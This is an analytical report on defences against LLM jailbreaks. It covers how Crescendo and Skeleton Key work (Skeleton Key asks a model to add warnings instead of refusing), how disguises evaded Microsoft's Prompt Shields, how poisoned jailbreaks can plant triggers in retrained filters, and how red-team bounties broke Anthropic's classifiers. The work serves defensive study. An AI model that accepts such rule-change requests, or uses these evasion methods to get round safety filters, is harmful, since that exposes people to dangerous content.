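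A product can also end a conversation when it detects something harmful. Cygnet's chat website did this, although its API let the conversation continue. Scale AI's study counted only the jailbreaks that succeeded before the cutoff to get its figure of 70.4%. Ignoring the cutoff would have raised the figure to 77.5%. Testers eventually got 186 requests through, 169 of them before Cygnet detected anything harmful, so ending the conversation would stop only 17.

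Microsoft's first answer to Crescendo was a filter that reads the whole conversation, but some newer attacks would evade even a good filter of this kind. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues describe attacks that split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts, use a separate conversation for each, and combine the answers afterwards. To catch this, a provider would have to connect a user's requests across conversations, and an attacker with several accounts could make that difficult.

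## Skeleton Key and Microsoft's Prompt Shields filter

A Skeleton Key attacker asks the model to change its rules, then asks for whatever those rules forbade. This nearly announces the real request, so Skeleton Key ought to be easier to filter than Crescendo, which conceals it. Microsoft never published a success rate for Skeleton Key, with or without Prompt Shields, so any evidence about how well the filter works has to come from other people's tests.

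### Why asking works

A chat model's safety rules are tendencies learned in training, not entries in a protected file. Safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests, other training teaches it to do what it is told, and a request to change the rules brings the two into conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) describe this in *IH-Challenge* as a classic difficulty. Training a model to follow instructions can make it more likely to comply with malicious ones, while safety training often makes it too cautious about harmless ones.

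Skeleton Key also starts with a request that looks small. According to Microsoft, the user asks the model to add to its guidelines, not abandon them. The model can still treat explosives as dangerous, but it gives a warning instead of refusing. Once the model agrees, its agreement is part of the conversation, and answering a blunt request for a harmful recipe is consistent with what it has already said. This is a plausible explanation of why the attack works, but Microsoft reported no experiment that tested it.

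The four layers that Microsoft recommended to customers act at different points in the attack. An input filter can catch the request to change the rules before it reaches the model. Customers can also use a system message to instruct the model in advance to reject any attempt to undermine its safety instructions. An output filter can catch a bomb recipe even if it starts with a warning, without detecting that the rules were changed. This filter should be particularly useful here, since Microsoft found that the jailbroken models withheld nothing. Abuse monitoring can identify customers who repeatedly send the request to change the rules.

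### The GPT-4 exception

GPT-4 resisted Skeleton Key except when the attack was in the system message. Microsoft concluded that it was harder for attackers to override GPT-4's behaviour because the model distinguishes system messages from user requests.

That is a reasonable reading, but it is based on one model. GPT-4o, a newer model from the same company, accepted the request from an ordinary user, so whatever protected GPT-4 evidently didn't carry over.

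Developers now train this distinction deliberately, as an "instruction hierarchy" that ranks the sources of a model's instructions. In OpenAI's current version, described by Guo and colleagues, the system message comes first, then the developer's message, then the user's, and last the results from tools such as a search engine. The model is supposed to work down the list, keeping track of which responses are still allowed:

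- If at least one allowed response also satisfies the next instruction, only the responses that satisfy both remain allowed.
- If none does, the model ignores the new instruction.

Suppose a system message forbids instructions for making explosives, and a user asks the model to answer everything but add a warning where needed. If the user then asks how to deep-fry a turkey, the model can obey both instructions by answering and warning about hot oil. It can't obey both when asked how to make explosives, so it ignores the user's rule and refuses. A model that always put the system message above the user's instructions could therefore agree to a Skeleton Key request and still never produce anything the system message forbids.

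The ranking protects only rules that appear in a higher-ranking message. If the system message is empty, a Skeleton Key request conflicts with nothing above it, and the model has only its safety training as a defense. If the attacker writes the system message, the ranking helps the attacker, as may have happened with GPT-4. OpenAI's separate level for developers should close this gap, because developers' instructions now rank below OpenAI's own.

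### How well the ranking holds

In an early study, *Control Illusion* (2025), Geng, Li and colleagues tested six leading models and found that separating system and user messages didn't reliably establish which took priority, even when the conflict was only about formatting. The models favoured some kinds of instruction over others regardless of which message contained them.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI got much better results with dedicated training. They gave GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, simple rules that a program could check, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model wrote messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break each rule, tested them on its current version and revised them. The researchers left jailbreaks out of the training because a program can't judge them objectively, but they tested whether the training made the model safer.

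| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 16 tests of instruction ranking | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resistance to human attackers who adapted | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| System message against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer's message against user | 83% | 95% |
| System message against developer's message | 86% | 86% |
| Unsafe behaviour, with a safety policy in the system message | 6.6% | 0.7% |

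OpenAI tested its own method, but the improvement is large and didn't come from the model refusing more. The model did become slightly less pleasant to use. In one comparison, its answers beat an older OpenAI model's 66% of the time, down from 71%.

Disappointingly, the training made no difference in tests that set system messages against developers' messages. An attacker with API access writes at the developer's level, the closest equivalent to the position from which Skeleton Key worked against GPT-4.

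*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) compared 32 model configurations from many developers. All three researchers work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products. When a user's request conflicted with the system message, the models followed the system message 84.6% of the time on average. The rate was 98.3% for GPT 5.4 and 93.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, but only 60.4% for Qwen 3 235B, a large open model. The average was higher, at 93.8%, for rules about permitted topics and opinions, which are most like the rules a Skeleton Key attacker wants to change.

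They also tested something close to Microsoft's advice about system messages. With a plainly stated rule, average compliance was 78.3%. When they strengthened the wording and told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, average compliance rose to 93.2%, and Qwen's rose from 33.1% to 70.6%. So the advice seems sound, and it takes almost no effort to follow.

Still, most of these tests involved restrictions such as forbidden words and restricted tools, and each gave the user only one message. A Skeleton Key attack should be harder because the model also learned in training to refuse what the attacker wants, but easier because the attacker can argue over several turns. The benchmark doesn't show which effect is larger.

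### Prompt Shields was already under attack

Dark Reading, a security news site, reported that Microsoft had "fixed the problem" in Azure by introducing new prompt shields. Microsoft itself had claimed less. The shields weren't new either. They had launched in March, and according to *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks* (Zarfati, 2024), the jailbreak part was an existing feature, Jailbreak Risk Detection, under a new name.

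On 6 June 2024, Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, told Microsoft that attackers could fully evade Prompt Shields or greatly reduce its accuracy. Mindgard made the problem public on 24 June in *Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield Guardrail Evasion* (2024). Microsoft announced its Skeleton Key fix two days later and didn't mention the problem.

According to Mindgard's *Bypassing Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, Microsoft rated the problem as moderate, promised fixes in upcoming updates and had deployed "stronger mitigations" by October 2024. Customers who ran a model through the Azure OpenAI service had to switch Prompt Shields on themselves, according to the post, unlike those who used the models that Azure hosts as a service. Some customers may well have assumed they had the protection when they didn't.

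Hackett, Birch and colleagues published the fullest account of the weakness in April 2025. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, they tested Prompt Shields and five other detectors. Most of the researchers worked for both Mindgard and Lancaster University. When the inputs were not disguised, Prompt Shields caught 89.7% of 78 jailbreaks and 58.9% of 476 prompt injections, which try to make a model follow unintended instructions. Skeleton Key could reasonably belong to either group.

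The researchers then disguised the same prompts, using two families of techniques, and measured how often the filter judged the result harmless.

| Share that Prompt Shields missed | Jailbreaks | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 10.3% | 41.1% |
| First family of disguises, average | 60.2% | 72.0% |
| Second family of disguises, average | 13.0% | 62.9% |

The first family was highly effective. The second made little difference for jailbreaks, where its results differed from those of undisguised prompts by about two of the 78. The study gives no date for its Azure tests, so it is unclear whether the high rates were measured with the mitigations that Microsoft had in place by October 2024.

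Even after a disguised prompt gets past the filter, it produces a harmful answer only if the model understands the request and complies with it. Hackett and colleagues acknowledge that their changes may have made the prompts less effective. Current models also seem very good at refusing disguised requests. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), ready-made disguised prompts succeeded in only 17 of roughly 50,000 attempts on Claude Fable 5 and 80 of a similar number on Claude Opus 4.8. The two studies used different disguises and prompts, so they don't conflict, but the 60% figure greatly overstates the danger to someone using Prompt Shields in front of a strong model.

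### One filter, very different scores

Later comparisons of commercial filters differ widely on how good Microsoft's is. In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it against three rivals, including one made by their own company. NeuralTrust, which also sells a competing filter, published a larger test in July 2026. Wavestone, a consultancy with no filter of its own in the comparison, published *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*. None of the three reported a separate result for Skeleton Key.

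| Test | What the testers ran | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Prompt Shields plus Azure's filter for harmful content | 83.9% of 852 | 14.5% of 166 borderline prompts |
| NeuralTrust | Prompt Shields | 33.0% of 10,800 | 0.0% of 10,800 |
| Wavestone | Azure Content Safety, default settings | 95% to 97% (range for three cloud providers' filters) | None |

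Both competitors found that their own product performed better. Li and colleagues scored theirs at 96.5%, and NeuralTrust's caught 92.0% on a test the company had built around its own attack categories. NeuralTrust admits that this gave its product an advantage and calls the other companies' results indicative.

Bias alone probably doesn't explain a range from 33% to over 90%. NeuralTrust tested in nine languages, and Prompt Shields did better in English (46%) and on attempts to override the model's instructions (70%), the category closest to Skeleton Key. Li and colleagues counted an attack as caught if either of two filters flagged it, with the harmful-content filter at its most sensitive setting. Wavestone attacked a complete system that included a model, so the model's own refusals may account for some of the 95% to 97%.

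Prompt Shields may also do better on familiar attacks. In July 2025 Microsoft described it as a probabilistic classifier, trained on known techniques and continually updated. Such a filter should do well on jailbreaks that have circulated online for years and worse on a competitor's newly written ones. It should also recognise Skeleton Key as published, since Microsoft had the text before anyone else did, but it may miss a reworded version.

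In its 2025 post, Microsoft says it designs products to limit the damage from a successful prompt injection, for example by restricting which files an assistant can open, so that it doesn't have to rely on blocking every attempt. This is a good defense against indirect attacks, but it does little against Skeleton Key, where the damage is the text of the model's answer.

### What a strict filter costs

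Microsoft's advice to set the strictest threshold probably applies more to Azure's filters for harmful content than to Prompt Shields, which gave testers only a yes or a no. The setting made a large difference in NeuralTrust's test of toxic language, where Azure's filter caught 84.0% at its most sensitive setting, 26.9% at the middle one and 3.6% at the least sensitive.

A stricter filter also raises more false alarms, and because attacks are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and that a filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. Out of a million prompts:

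- 100 are attacks, of which the filter catches 95.
- 999,900 are harmless, of which the filter flags 9,999.
- The filter raises 10,094 alarms, and 95 of them, or 0.94%, are correct.

More than 99% of blocked prompts would be harmless. If false alarms were random, someone who sent 50 harmless prompts a day would have about a 40% chance of being blocked at least once that day. For half of the blocks to be correct, the filter could block only about 1 in 10,500 harmless prompts.

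The same arithmetic makes NeuralTrust's comparison look less one-sided. Its own filter flagged 2.3% of harmless prompts, so at this rate of attacks it would catch 92 attacks per million prompts but raise about 23,000 false alarms. Prompt Shields would catch 33 attacks, but its false-alarm rate rounded to zero at three decimal places, so it would raise at most about 500 false alarms. Prompt Shields might be the sensible choice for a company running an assistant for office workers, but not for one worried about bioweapons.

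The 14.5% in Li and colleagues' test is far worse, but it doesn't apply to ordinary traffic because they took their harmless prompts from collections of attacks, and nearly all of those prompts looked suspicious.

A noisy filter can be more useful for abuse monitoring than for blocking. With the hypothetical filter above, someone who sends 20 attacks sets off about 19 alarms, while someone who sends 20 harmless prompts sets off 0.2 on average. A provider that waits for several alarms from the same account will therefore accuse far fewer innocent people than if it acted on every alarm. It will still accuse some, because a toxicologist whose legitimate work triggers the filter once will probably trigger it again.

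### Does Skeleton Key still work?

No published study appears to compare the original Skeleton Key attack's success on an Azure model with Prompt Shields on and off, or to repeat Microsoft's 2024 tests on models from 2025 and 2026. An experiment on blocking jailbreaks from a single example included Skeleton Key but didn't test Prompt Shields.

Broader tests suggest that an attack this simple would now fail on some leading models. Microsoft had presented Skeleton Key as close to a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all forbidden requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) looked for methods that worked more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found none for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

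In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three recent open models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked directly. Perhaps the wording of a familiar jailbreak now makes some models more cautious.

But newer models are not always safer. In the red-team study of Anthropic's models, a single persuasive message succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% on its successor, Fable 5.1. This kind of message is more similar to Skeleton Key than a disguised prompt is.

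If Skeleton Key does fail on a current Azure model, the published record can't show whether Prompt Shields or newer training stopped it.

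## An experiment in blocking all three attacks from one example

Once a provider has an example of a new jailbreak, it can update its filter to recognise the attack. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, November 2024) measured how well such updates work against all three disclosed attacks, using a filter from Meta instead of Microsoft's.

Attackers had broken some of the best published defences within hours of their release. Peng and colleagues therefore suggested that developers put less effort into building a defence that never fails and more into noticing new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which helped fund the lead author and later adopted the method.

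### How the experiment worked

The researchers placed Llama Guard 2, Meta's input filter, in front of GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all now old models. They attacked these systems with many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo, Skeleton Key, PAIR, ReNeLLM and Cipher. PAIR uses one model to keep rewording a request until another complies, ReNeLLM hides the request inside a task such as finishing code, and Cipher encodes the request.

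The test, called RapidResponseBench, had four steps:

1. The researchers ran each attack on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and gave the defender a few of the successes, in some cases only one per attack.
2. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote 1,000 imitations of each attack, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers called this "jailbreak proliferation".
3. They updated the defence using the examples, the imitations and harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
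4. They tested the updated defence with the same attacks on 100 new requests, and with a variant of each attack on 100 more.

A Llama 3 70B classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. The researchers compared five ways of updating the defence.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the filter | Trains Llama Guard 2 on the attacks, imitations and harmless prompts | Best on both known attacks and variants |
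| Pattern-matching rules | A model writes text patterns, and the system blocks any prompt that matches one | Strong on known attacks, much weaker on variants |
| Simple classifier | Turns each prompt into numbers that represent its meaning, then sorts harmful from harmless | Much weaker on variants |
| Examples for the filter | Shows the filter the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt | Lost less of its effect on variants than the rules did |
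| Added reminder | Adds a short text to the user's prompt to steer the model away from complying | Sometimes better on variants than on known attacks |

Retraining the filter from one example of each attack cut the average success rate by 99.6% on the same attacks and by 93.6% on variants. Pattern-matching rules also cut success on the known attacks more than fifteenfold. But an attacker can evade a rule by changing the wording it matches, whereas retraining exposes the filter to hundreds of forms of the same strategy.

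Retraining the filter on imitations worked much better than retraining it on the single examples alone. With only the single examples, repeated many times, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over known attacks and variants. With 1,000 imitations of each attack, the average fell to about 1.3%. By then the known attacks almost never worked, so nearly all the remaining successes must have come from variants, which succeeded about 2.5% of the time. If tries were independent, an attacker using variants would have a 22% chance of at least one success in ten tries and a 72% chance in 50.

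Many of the imitations were poor, but their quality mattered less than their number. One Skeleton Key imitation was meant to be a request for a bomb but became a request for instructions to build a device that would warn a community about emergencies. A filter could still learn something from this example because it contained the request to change the model's rules, but the filter might also learn to block innocent questions about emergencies.

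### How the three disclosed attacks fared

Peng and colleagues published the results for each attack only as charts, without exact figures, but the averages limit how successful any one attack could have remained. If all six attacks started with the same success rate, a 99.6% average reduction would leave no known attack with more than 2.4% of its original success, so the retrained filter must have blocked the published versions of all three. The result for variants is less reassuring, because one of the six could have kept up to 38% of its original success if the filter had stopped the other five completely.

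**Many-shot jailbreaking** hardly needed a new fix, because the plain attack never got past Llama Guard 2, even before the update. A prompt full of harmful dialogues is easy to recognise. To have something to test, the researchers added a sentence to each of the attack's user messages that misled the filter. Even then, the attack never worked on GPT-4o, so the many-shot results come only from the two small open models. The added sentence was the same each time, so the retrained filter may have learned to spot that sentence rather than the many-shot pattern. The variant only used more shots. A harder test would have used the long, harmless texts that later researchers found could also weaken a model's safety training.

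The Skeleton Key variant kept the request to change the model's rules and added a second instruction encouraging the model to agree. A filter trained on the original attack could still look for that request, which is the most recognisable part of the attack.

The Crescendo variant encoded the user's messages. This changes how the conversation looks, but it may also make the attack easier to catch, because the filter had just been trained on encoded messages from the Cipher attack. A real attacker would be more likely to write in ordinary English and approach the subject by a different route, and the experiment didn't include a variant like that.

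The 93.6% reduction is therefore good evidence that a filter can learn more than the exact text of an attack, but the variants tested were fairly mild.

### The cost to harmless users

All five updates made the system refuse more harmless prompts. Retraining the filter increased these refusals the least, partly because the researchers set the retrained filter's threshold so that its refusal rate on the training data stayed the same.

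WildChat is also an easy test of over-refusal. The collection excluded prompts that two moderation tools had flagged as inappropriate, so it probably contained few borderline questions, such as a novelist asking which poisons are hard to detect. The retrained filter had also been trained on other WildChat prompts, while the original Llama Guard 2 probably hadn't. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that this training explained part of the good result. The experiment shows that the update wouldn't affect people asking for help with an email, but the retrained filter might still block more of a toxicologist's legitimate questions.

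### How long an update lasts

Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, so nobody studied the updated filter to find a way around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) criticises this kind of testing across the field. Peng and colleagues warned in *Rapid Response* that attackers who knew about the method might design attacks to exploit it.

Even without such attackers, filters go out of date. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a filter on the first month of data and did not update it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

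With 1 in 1,000 harmless prompts wrongly flagged, retraining the filter every week cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. The filter trained on its own labels for the new prompts, which worked as well as having people label everything. This was possible because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the filter to recognise most of the new ones.

That process fails on a completely new kind of attack, because the filter would label it harmless and then train on the wrong label. Piet and colleagues built a second detector for such cases, which combines a suspected jailbreak with other harmful questions and checks whether a model answers them. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks and flagged 1% of harmless prompts, but it caught some new attacks that the retrained filter had missed.

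The study covered only single messages, so its results don't apply to Crescendo. It also assumed that attackers either didn't know about the filter or didn't try to get around it. The 5.5% figure measures how far ordinary jailbreaks drift in nine months, and a determined attacker could probably defeat a fixed filter much sooner.

In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), an automated attack that adapts by learning from its failures succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests with no defence, and on 97.9% with Llama Guard 3, the successor to the filter that Peng and colleagues had used. SafeHarbor, which looks up relevant safety rules for each request, only reduced the success rate to 93.4%. Neither defence received updates during the attack, so the results show how little protection a filter may give between updates, but they don't show whether updating it would have helped.

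Other researchers have made the updates faster or more automatic. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that needed a median of two training steps to reach its best performance against each new wave of attacks, compared with four for a version of Llama Guard. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes six rounds in which a filter already in commercial use searched live traffic for its own failures and retrained on them. The filter's training data pairs each harmful example with a similar harmless one, which should prevent some of the over-refusal that WildChat couldn't detect. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports catching 93.1% of attacks at the input stage with a system that adds to its own records of known jailbreaks, but it still describes new attacks as a weakness of most defences.

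The natural next experiment would alternate between attack and defence. Attackers would get some time with the updated filter, the defender would retrain it on whatever they found, and the researchers would measure whether each round took the attackers longer. No published study appears to have done this with RapidResponseBench. Rapid response would be a real defence if the attackers needed ten times as long after five rounds, but if they needed about the same time, the provider would have to keep retraining its filter without getting any safer.

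### Poisoning the update

Automatic retraining also gives attackers a new target, because some of the training data now comes from them. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested what would happen if an attacker tampered with jailbreaks and then deliberately let the provider catch them. The step that turns one example into many imitations then multiplies the damage.

They retrained Llama Guard 4, a later version of Meta's filter, on 3,000 imitations and 3,000 harmless prompts. Poisoning 1% of this data took only 18 tampered jailbreaks. In one test, the resulting filter missed 96% of plainly harmful requests that contained the attacker's chosen trigger. In another, it blocked 98% of harmless questions about professional law, with little effect on most other subjects. A provider might not notice such a narrow failure for some time.

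Two defences helped. A model that inspected each jailbreak before the imitation step missed 10.3% of the tampered ones and wrongly rejected 3.8% of the others. Writing the imitations with a model specially trained to resist hidden instructions worked even better, and cut the false alarms on law questions from 98% to zero. Huang and colleagues didn't adapt their attack to that model, and they expect an adapted attack to be more successful.

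They conclude that a rapid response system can't adapt quickly, generalise well and resist tampering all at once. Their experiments don't quite establish this, since replacing one model stopped the attack they tried without any obvious loss of speed. But if a provider has people check the examples before retraining, its response will be slower.

### How fast developers respond

RapidResponseBench measures how many examples a defender needs, not how many hours, and it starts when the defender already has a successful attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that a provider could recognise harmful answers after sending them but couldn't check them thoroughly beforehand, because users expect an immediate reply and careful checking is slow and expensive.

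That assumption is reasonable for a large provider. Anthropic later runs more powerful classifiers to look for jailbreaks that its live filters missed. It also pays outsiders to report jailbreaks and has companies search public forums and black markets for them. But limits on keeping and reading customers' data restrict how much it can monitor.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) set out the company's safeguards against help with biological weapons. Anthropic cited *Rapid Response* as an important reason to believe that it could fix jailbreaks quickly, and aimed to strengthen its classifiers "within days to weeks", depending on the threat. It gave no measured response times, but expected the reports it paid for to provide data on how fast it could respond.

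OpenAI's published evidence mostly concerns fixes before release. From May to August 2025, OpenAI worked on its biosecurity safeguards with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. VentureBeat reported that in separate tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can carry out tasks online, 16 biosafety researchers submitted 110 attacks. Sixteen of the attacks exceeded OpenAI's risk threshold, and OpenAI deployed fixes before the launch.

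AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of those safeguards, points out that this evidence doesn't show how hard it would be to find new vulnerabilities after OpenAI fixed the ones testers had found. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* gives a reason to worry. Government testers from the US and UK built a system that gradually improved a weak jailbreak until it became an effective universal one. RapidResponseBench left out this kind of adaptation. Anthropic then used the testers' result to improve its safeguards.

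The difficulty of finding the next jailbreak matters as much as how quickly the provider blocks it. Suppose an attacker starts looking for a new jailbreak as soon as the old one stops working. If finding one takes *D* days and the provider takes *F* days to block it, the attacker has a working jailbreak for *F* / (*F* + *D*) of the time.

| Time to find a new jailbreak | Time to block it | Share of the time with a working jailbreak |
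|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1 week | 97% |
| 6 hours | 1 day | 80% |
| 30 days | 1 week | 19% |
| 30 days | 1 day | 3% |

The six-hour figure has a real basis in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, which reports that UK AISI took no longer than that to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. AISI's testers are far more skilled than most attackers, so the lower half of the table may be closer to what an ordinary criminal would face.

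Peng and colleagues thought rapid response would suit cases where an attacker needs a long series of answers, but would be inadequate where one answer could cause serious damage. Anthropic made a similar argument about biological weapons, which take a lot of knowledge and repeated help to make. However, an attacker could still ask a great many questions in a week.

In June 2026, a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 tested this approach in public. Within days of the model's release, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken it and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. CNAS reports that when Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic then withdrew it from public use, and it was still unavailable on 26 June.

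This doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic's method failed. The company described the problem as a possible narrow jailbreak and said it had received only "verbal evidence" of it. If so, it lacked an example of the attack, which even the fastest method in *Rapid Response* needs.

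## Classifiers trained on written rules, and how long they held

Every update in *Rapid Response* started from a captured example of an attack, whereas Anthropic's later filters start from a description of what the model must not give anyone, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. If a filter can detect those instructions in an answer, it matters much less whether the attacker used hundreds of invented dialogues, a gradually escalating conversation or a new trick.

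### From written rules to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version, which began with a plain-English list of what is allowed and what is forbidden. Anthropic calls this list a constitution. For chemical weapons, the forbidden side includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed side includes explaining high-school chemistry. The allowed side is essential because a filter trained only on forbidden material would probably flag most chemistry.

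The researchers turned the rules into a filter in four steps:

1. A model with no safety training wrote questions covering every category on both lists, then answered them. Another model removed any accidental refusals.
2. The researchers multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model that had read descriptions of known jailbreaks invented new ones, including very long prompts and attacks spread over several turns.
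4. The researchers trained two language models on the results, one as an input filter and one as an output filter, and added a pool of ordinary harmless material to reduce false alarms.

After each token the model writes, the output filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. This largely avoids the delay that Peng and colleagues had thought would make thorough checks impractical, but the user may read the start of a harmful answer before the filter stops it.

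Sharma and colleagues write that the output filter handles many common jailbreaks, including many-shot jailbreaking. The input filter mainly protects the output filter and is trained to block requests for coded or disguised answers, which the output filter might miss. The system can therefore work without recognising most attacks, as long as it recognises attempts to hide the answer, which turned out to be its weak point.

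### A strict prototype and a usable version

Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 took an active part over two months. They had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got answers to all ten. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent between 3,242 and 7,417 hours trying.

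None of the 113 reports succeeded on every question. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safety training gave. Nine reports succeeded on more than six questions. When the researchers required a level of detail similar to that model's instead of half, no report succeeded on more than five.

Some testers tried gradual, multi-turn approaches similar to Crescendo. None of the successful attacks used many-shot jailbreaking. In the best reports, testers mostly exploited the grading system, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by getting a very long answer that earned points through volume. Their scores therefore probably overstate how useful the answers were.

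One reported jailbreak seemed to beat all ten questions, because a fault in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. Anthropic didn't count this against the filters, which is fair, but a real attacker could still have exploited the fault.

Sharma and colleagues also argue that a partial jailbreak is much less dangerous than a universal one, because making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is only 0.6%. But the steps are unlikely to be independent, and an attacker who gets eight of the ten answers might find the other two in a library.

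The prototype's bigger problem was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. No company could sell a chatbot that refused so often, so the human tests showed that a filter could be very strong if it didn't also have to be usable.

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that took less compute to run and had a longer list of allowed content, this time to block help with chemical weapons. They tested it with thousands of machine-generated jailbreaks, including a kind the filters hadn't been trained on. The attack success rate fell from 86% with safety training alone to 4.4% with the filters. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which wasn't statistically significant. Running the model with the filters took 23.7% more compute.

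Those results are good for ordinary users but less good for chemists, because refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions. The improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic when the researchers applied it to the wider rules on all four kinds of weapon. Human attackers had spent their thousands of hours on the version that refused nearly half of all requests, and the usable version had faced only automated attacks.

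### Five days in public

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model protected by the filters. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people took part, sending more than 300,000 messages and spending roughly 3,700 hours in total.

Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because the participant who devised the second had to supply parts of one answer. Anthropic had added cash prizes on the third day, so it's hard to say whether participants succeeded because of the extra time or the extra motivation.

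Anthropic pointed out two ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. Anthropic never changed the filters during the week, whereas a provider that noticed an attack could update them. An automated grader also told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. This second difference matters a lot for an amateur, but less for a trained chemist, who could judge many of the answers by reading them.

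The 3,700 hours are the total time spent by everyone who took part, including people who gave up early, so they don't measure how long it takes to find a jailbreak. Later tests came closer to measuring that.

### What broke, and what Anthropic changed

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had testers attack Claude Sonnet 3.7 protected by the original design, which filters inputs and outputs separately. The testers found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each by their own estimates. Anthropic's summary for general readers mentions only one universal jailbreak of the first-generation system, apparently the one from the public challenge.

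The attacks exploited the gap between the two filters. Some scattered a harmful request through harmless material, so the input filter didn't detect it. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only next to the question, which the output filter didn't receive.

Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", a single filter that reads the model's reply together with the conversation that led to it. It is similar to Microsoft's conversation filter against Crescendo, but Anthropic published numbers for its filter.

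The new filter took 50% more computation to run than the old pair, so the researchers put a lighter check in front of it. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the protected model already computes as it generates text. The probe adds almost no computation. If its score passes a threshold, which happened with about 5.5% of real traffic, a separate classifier also examines the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. A false alarm from the probe therefore uses some extra computing time but doesn't block anyone by itself. The two also tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

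OpenAI's biology safeguards have a similar two-stage design, except that the first stage looks for the topic of biology and not for a jailbreak.

In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Serious jailbreaks | Testers' messages | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty programme | Real traffic refused | Cost of filtering, relative to the first system |
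|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 1, after 100 hours | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Anthropic says the final system costs about 1% as much to run as Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

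The improvement in security is less certain than it looks in the table, because there were so few jailbreaks. If the final system had been no better than the first, testers sending 198,000 messages would have found 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 messages, less than half the original rate, so Anthropic probably did make progress. There isn't enough evidence to rank the newer systems. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments partway through, which may have affected how hard people tried.

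Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, with substantial effort and automated tools, so a zero in the table doesn't guarantee that none exist. The bounty testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and their one serious jailbreak took 30 hours to find.

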